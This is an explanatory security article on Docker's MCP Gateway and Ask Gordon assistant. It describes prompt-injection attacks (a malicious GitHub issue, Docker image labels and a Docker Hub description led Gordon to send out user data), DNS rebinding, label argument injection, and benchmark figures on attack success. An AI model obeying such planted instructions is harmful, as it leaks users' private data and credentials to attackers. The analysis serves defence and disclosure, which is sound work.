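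This weakens the protection that a small profile gives. Suppose an agent can read GitHub but has no tool for publishing anything. A malicious issue could instruct it to find and add a server that sends web requests, then use it to send private data to the attacker's address. The agent may be able to add such a server without any action from the user. In Docker's launch demonstration, the agent adds a DuckDuckGo search server that needs no configuration. The code example with `add_issue_comment` also starts a server for curl, a common program for sending web requests, without giving it a credential.

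An injected agent would still face some obstacles. It can add only servers in the catalog, so a company can reduce the risk with a small private catalog. Servers for services such as Notion require the user to sign in first. If the client requires confirmation for every call, the user would see the request to add a server. Docker states that Dynamic MCP "maintains the same security model" as a fixed setup, with the "key difference" that agents can add tools while running. That difference is serious for an agent that reads text from strangers. Docker has not published a test of whether an injected agent would add servers in this way.

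### GatewayBench

Letting an agent search for tools can also improve security, because it reads fewer descriptions that might be malicious. In October 2026, *GATEWAYBENCH* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues) measured this by comparing four gateways that show the agent every tool at once with three that make it search. Docker's gateway was not among the seven.

The benchmark's 524 tasks include ordinary work and attacks in areas such as finance and travel booking. To imitate a large company's setup, the researchers could add up to 1,500 irrelevant tools from a pool of 11,118 collected from Docker's catalog and another provider, Arcade.dev. These tools had real descriptions but returned an error when called, so the results don't measure the safety of the servers in Docker's catalog.

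The table shows average results with no extra tools. The attacks are indirect, meaning the malicious instruction comes from a tool or the data it returns rather than from the user's prompt. OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw are programs for running agents.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, all tools shown | Attacks that succeeded, agent searches | Ordinary tasks completed, all tools shown | Ordinary tasks completed, agent searches |
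| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 60.5% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 47.2% | 30.9% | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 42.5% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 71.8% |

The GPT-5.4 row is the most informative because that model completed about as many ordinary tasks with either kind of gateway, yet attacks succeeded about a third less often when it had to search. In the first row, the agents that had to search often failed at ordinary tasks too, so many of the attacks probably failed because the agents performed poorly in general. The researchers ran each test only once, and both models are now old, so small differences mean little.

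Almost all of that improvement was against attacks planted in the tools themselves. With GPT-5.4, these attacks succeeded about 31% of the time when the agent searched for tools, compared with 45–54% when it saw every tool, depending on the number of extra tools. The success rate also depended on the design of the search. It was about 20% for Bifrost, which shortens tool descriptions and so can cut off the malicious part, and 41% for Enkrypt.

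The two kinds of gateway differed by at most about 3 percentage points on attacks planted in the data that tools return. The GitHub issue is an attack of this kind. The agent had good reason to use the tool that reads issues, so it would have read the same malicious text even if it had needed to search for that tool first.

Unlike the designs that Zheng and colleagues tested, Dynamic MCP leaves the profile's tools visible and adds search on top, so a poisoned description in the profile still reaches the model. It also lets an agent connect servers that the user never chose, whereas the tested agents searched among servers already connected for them. For someone with hundreds of tools, search may be worth having just because the model processes less text. With 1,500 extra tools, GPT-5.4 processed an average of 233,300 tokens (pieces of text) per turn when it was given every tool and 12,600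 when it searched. A developer who needs only a handful of tools to work through public issues gains little from Dynamic MCP and would be safer turning it off.

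## Three flaws that turned the gateway into a way in

Taking over the gateway gives an attacker much more access than taking over one tool server, because the gateway manages the credentials for every server in the user's profiles and starts their containers. A compromised tool server exposes only its own credentials and the folders shared with it.

To start a container, the gateway sends a request to the Docker daemon, the background program that creates and runs containers. Programs usually reach the daemon through a special file called the Docker socket. A gateway running in a container cannot use that file unless someone shares it with that container. Docker's own example for Docker Compose, a tool that starts containers from a configuration file, shares it.

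On Linux, control of the socket amounts to control of the machine, because the daemon normally runs as root, the account with unlimited rights. Docker explains in its security guide that anyone who can command the daemon can start a container that shares the host's entire disk, and then change any file on it. In another example, from September 2025, Docker gives the gateway read-only access to the socket. This adds little protection, because the gateway can still use the socket to start containers.

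The security company Quarkslab limits its warning about the socket to Linux, because Docker Desktop manages containers differently on Windows and macOS. The user's files can still be at risk on those systems. In August 2025, Docker fixed a Docker Desktop flaw that let a malicious container send commands to Docker without access to the socket, and warned that the flaw could expose files on the user's computer.

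Three flaws disclosed between December 2025 and June 2026 gave outsiders part of the gateway's power.

### DNS rebinding

By default, the client starts the gateway and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), so no other program can connect. The gateway also has "sse" and "streaming" modes, in which it runs a web server on a network port so that several clients can share it. Miggo, a security company that analyzed the code, found that this web server originally had no authentication, so any program that could reach the port could use the tools.

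The user's browser is one such program. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data from another, but they identify a site by its name, not by the numeric address behind the name. DNS rebinding exploits this:

1. The user opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page that carries a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the attacker's domain name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and loads a script from the attacker's server.
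2. The attacker changes the directory entry to the address that every computer uses for itself.
3. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser delivers it to the gateway on the user's machine, but treats the gateway as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read the reply.

The script could then call any tool behind the gateway. If a GitHub server was connected, for example, the script could have used the user's token to read private repositories. Because the attack involved neither a language model nor the client, the attacker didn't need a prompt injection and the client's requests for confirmation never appeared. As in the GitHub issue attack, containers would not have prevented the theft.

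MITRE's official record, *DNS Rebinding vulnerability present when running MCP Gateway* (2025), identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-64443 and rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) rates it 9.6 using an older version of the scoring system. The scores differ partly because the newer version accounts for special conditions, and this attack worked only if the user had chosen one of the network modes. The lower score is a fair guide for most users, but the higher one is closer for anyone who ran the gateway in streaming mode. When MITRE published the record on December 3, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

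Docker had fixed the flaw on November 14, in version 0.28.0. The gateway now checks which site a request comes from and requires a secret token for everything except a basic health check. But according to Docker's release notes, the gateway skips the security checks in "container environments" so that containers started with Compose can connect to each other. Collabnix's *Using Docker MCP Gateway with Docker Compose* gives an example that opens the gateway's port to the host machine. The update may not protect a setup like that.

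### Docker's earlier advice about MCP Inspector

On September 23, 2025, seven weeks before fixing this weakness in the gateway, Docker published a post about a similar attack on MCP Inspector, a tool that developers use to debug tool servers. Part of the Inspector listened on a network port, accepted requests without authentication and could start any program on the machine. A malicious web page could therefore send it a command to run. Instead of DNS rebinding, the attack exploited the fact that browsers treated the address 0.0.0.0 as the user's own machine. The Inspector flaw had a severity of 9.4, and the tool's developers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

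Docker offered the gateway as protection and called its stdio mode "attack-proof". In that mode the gateway doesn't listen for connections, so a web page cannot connect to it. But installing the gateway would not have protected a developer who kept running an old Inspector, because the gateway does not replace a debugging tool. That developer needed to update the Inspector, which the post also recommends.

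The post acknowledged that DNS rebinding could work against the gateway in streaming mode, even when the gateway ran in a container. It advised users of that mode to add firewall rules, monitoring, and either a VPN or an authenticated proxy. A VPN or an ordinary firewall would not have helped much, because the malicious request comes from a browser on the user's own machine. An authenticated proxy could have worked if the browser could not bypass it.

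Docker also supplied a sample interceptor, which blocks tool calls whose arguments mention the local machine together with a word such as "port" or "socket". A web page could use the gateway to read a GitHub repository without mentioning either. Docker's launch post for the gateway, published in July, had used sse mode in an example without mentioning the risk.

Docker had already dealt with a closely related problem in its main product. The daemon once accepted commands on a local network port, but web pages could send forged requests to that port, so Docker replaced it with the socket in version 0.5.2.

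### DockerDash

Ask Gordon is the AI assistant built into Docker Desktop and Docker's command-line tools. When a user asks about an image, Gordon reads the image's labels, which are descriptive text attached by whoever built the image. Researchers at Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, found that Gordon would follow instructions hidden in a label. They named the flaw DockerDash.

The Hacker News (2026) describes a possible attack in which the attacker publishes an image with instructions in a label and the victim asks Gordon about that image. Gordon treats the instructions as part of its task and sends tool calls to the gateway, which passes them on. The tools then carry them out with the victim's Docker permissions. The victim never has to run the image, so even someone who asked about an unfamiliar image before deciding whether to run it could have triggered the attack.

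On the command line and in cloud setups, the attacker could run Docker commands and so execute code. In Docker Desktop, Gordon had read-only permissions, which limited the attack to stealing data, according to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*. That data could include the names of installed tools, the folders shared with containers, and the network layout. Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* also lists environment variables.

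The attacker could get the data out by making Gordon put it into an outgoing request. One way was to have Gordon display an image from the attacker's site, with the stolen data in the image's URL. Loading the image would then send the data to the attacker.

Noma rated DockerDash critical and reported it to Docker on September 17, 2025. Docker confirmed it on October 13 and released a fix on November 6 in Docker Desktop 4.50.0. Noma published its findings on February 3, 2026. Gordon no longer displays images from user-supplied URLs, and it asks for confirmation before calling any MCP tool.

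The same update fixed a related flaw that researchers at Pillar Security had found. Cohen (2025), in *Ask Gordon, Meet the Attacker*, explains that the researchers put a short instruction in the description of a repository on Docker Hub. When they asked Gordon to describe the repository, it followed the instruction to a web page they controlled, where it found further instructions. It then collected information about the user's software builds and sent it with the chat history to the researchers' server, all within seconds.

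A strict list of permitted web domains would probably have stopped the attack as Pillar carried it out. Gordon had to contact the researchers' server to fetch further instructions and again to deliver the data, and the list would have blocked both requests. Cohen argues that such a list would not have stopped the attack, because the first instruction was on Docker Hub, a site that Gordon had to trust. An attacker could have put all the instructions there, but would still have needed a permitted site that could receive the data.

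Docker did not issue a CVE number for Pillar's finding because Gordon was still in beta. A company relying on Docker's list of security announcements could have missed both problems, because the list has no entry for version 4.50.0.

### Whether the gateway was at fault

Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, says the gateway "cannot distinguish" between an authorized instruction and a label that describes an image. According to SecurityWeek, Noma also faults Gordon for trusting the labels, the gateway for treating Gordon's requests as authorized by the user, and the tools for having too much visibility into the system.

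Levi is right that the gateway couldn't tell the difference, but it never sees the user's original request. Gordon, the assistant, had access to both the user's question and the label, so it was the natural place to separate them, or at least to ask the user before acting. Docker's fixes are consistent with this. Both changed Gordon, and the release notes for that November's gateway versions list no comparable change.

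The gateway is still partly to blame. Docker had launched it as a "secure enforcement point" between agents and tools, but by default it let an assistant that reads text from strangers call tools that run commands. A default rule against such calls would have limited the damage in every client. The new confirmation step protects only Gordon users, and it depends on them reading each request, which many people stop doing, as the GitHub issue attack showed.

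Cloud Native Now's *Noma Security Identifies Security Flaw in Docker AI Assistant* notes that Noma sells a platform for securing agents, which gives the company a commercial interest in treating DockerDash as a problem with the design of agents in general. The chain of events Noma describes is still credible, because Docker confirmed the flaw and Pillar hijacked the same assistant in a similar way.

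### CVE-2026-55887

The most severe attack on the gateway itself did not involve a language model. In September 2025, Docker released version 0.21.0, which let users run a tool server directly from an image without a catalog entry. The user gives the image's address with the prefix `docker://`, and the gateway looks for the server's settings in a label on the image. An example label in Docker's documentation contains the server's name, description, start command, environment variables and the secret it needs.

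The gateway accepted much more than that. CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026), a French security team's bulletin reproducing Docker's advisory, reports that the gateway copied the label into a general-purpose record for tool servers. That record also had fields for shared folders, the user account inside the container and permitted network hosts. The gateway overwrote only the field for the image's address, then added settings from the record to the `docker run` command that started the container without checking whether they came from a trusted source.

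Whoever wrote the label could therefore remove the container's main protections by giving it access to the host's entire disk and the Docker socket and running its code as root. The gateway, which is supposed to confine the server, would apply these settings itself.

The gateway still applied its usual no-new-privileges setting, but this made no difference because the malicious code had root rights and access to the host's files from the start.

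The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 up to but not including 0.42.2, and Docker rated its severity at 8.7. An attacker could exploit it only if the victim referred to the malicious image by a `docker://` address, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026).

Docker's advisory adds another route, in which the victim's catalog takes its information from the malicious image. According to Docker's March 2026 documentation, people could put `docker://` addresses in catalogs and share those catalogs through a registry. A victim might therefore have imported someone else's catalog containing the image's address without typing the address themselves. People who used only Docker's own catalog were probably safe unless an attacker got a malicious image into it.

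Jabr Al-Otaibi, a researcher at DarkCov, found the flaw, and Docker received the report on May 20, 2026. Docker published its advisory on June 16, and Zero Day Initiative followed on June 24. By then the vulnerable feature had been available for more than eight months.

In version 0.42.2, the gateway takes only descriptive fields from the label and ignores any that control how the container runs. This is safer than a list of forbidden settings, because the gateway will ignore any such setting Docker adds later unless someone allows it. The fix probably makes the feature less convenient, because users would have to supply commands, environment variables and secrets in another way. Docker's advisory counts these among the settings that affect how the container runs, so the label in the older documentation should no longer work in full.

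Docker knew about this kind of mistake. Its security guide tells developers whose programs create containers to check parameters carefully, so that a malicious user can't add their own settings. In February 2026, Docker also fixed a flaw in Docker Model Runner, its tool for running AI models, that let an attacker inject runtime options, but a similar weakness remained in the gateway for almost four more months.

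DockerDash and CVE-2026-55887 both started with text that a stranger had attached to an image, and in both cases software let that text control something. Docker could repair the gateway's label reader thoroughly because ordinary code can ignore every field that isn't on a short list. Gordon is harder to repair because it has to read a label's text to describe the image, and that text may contain an instruction. The repaired gateway still accepts a description from the label. If it shows that description to a model, an attacker could use it for prompt injection, but could no longer use the label to change the container's settings.

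In the DNS rebinding attack, the web page sent valid requests to legitimate tool servers, and the gateway failed to check where they came from. The attack required no malicious image or misleading text. A secret token solves that problem without relying on a model's judgment or a user's attention, as long as the gateway requires it. A user with only one client can avoid the risk by staying with stdio.
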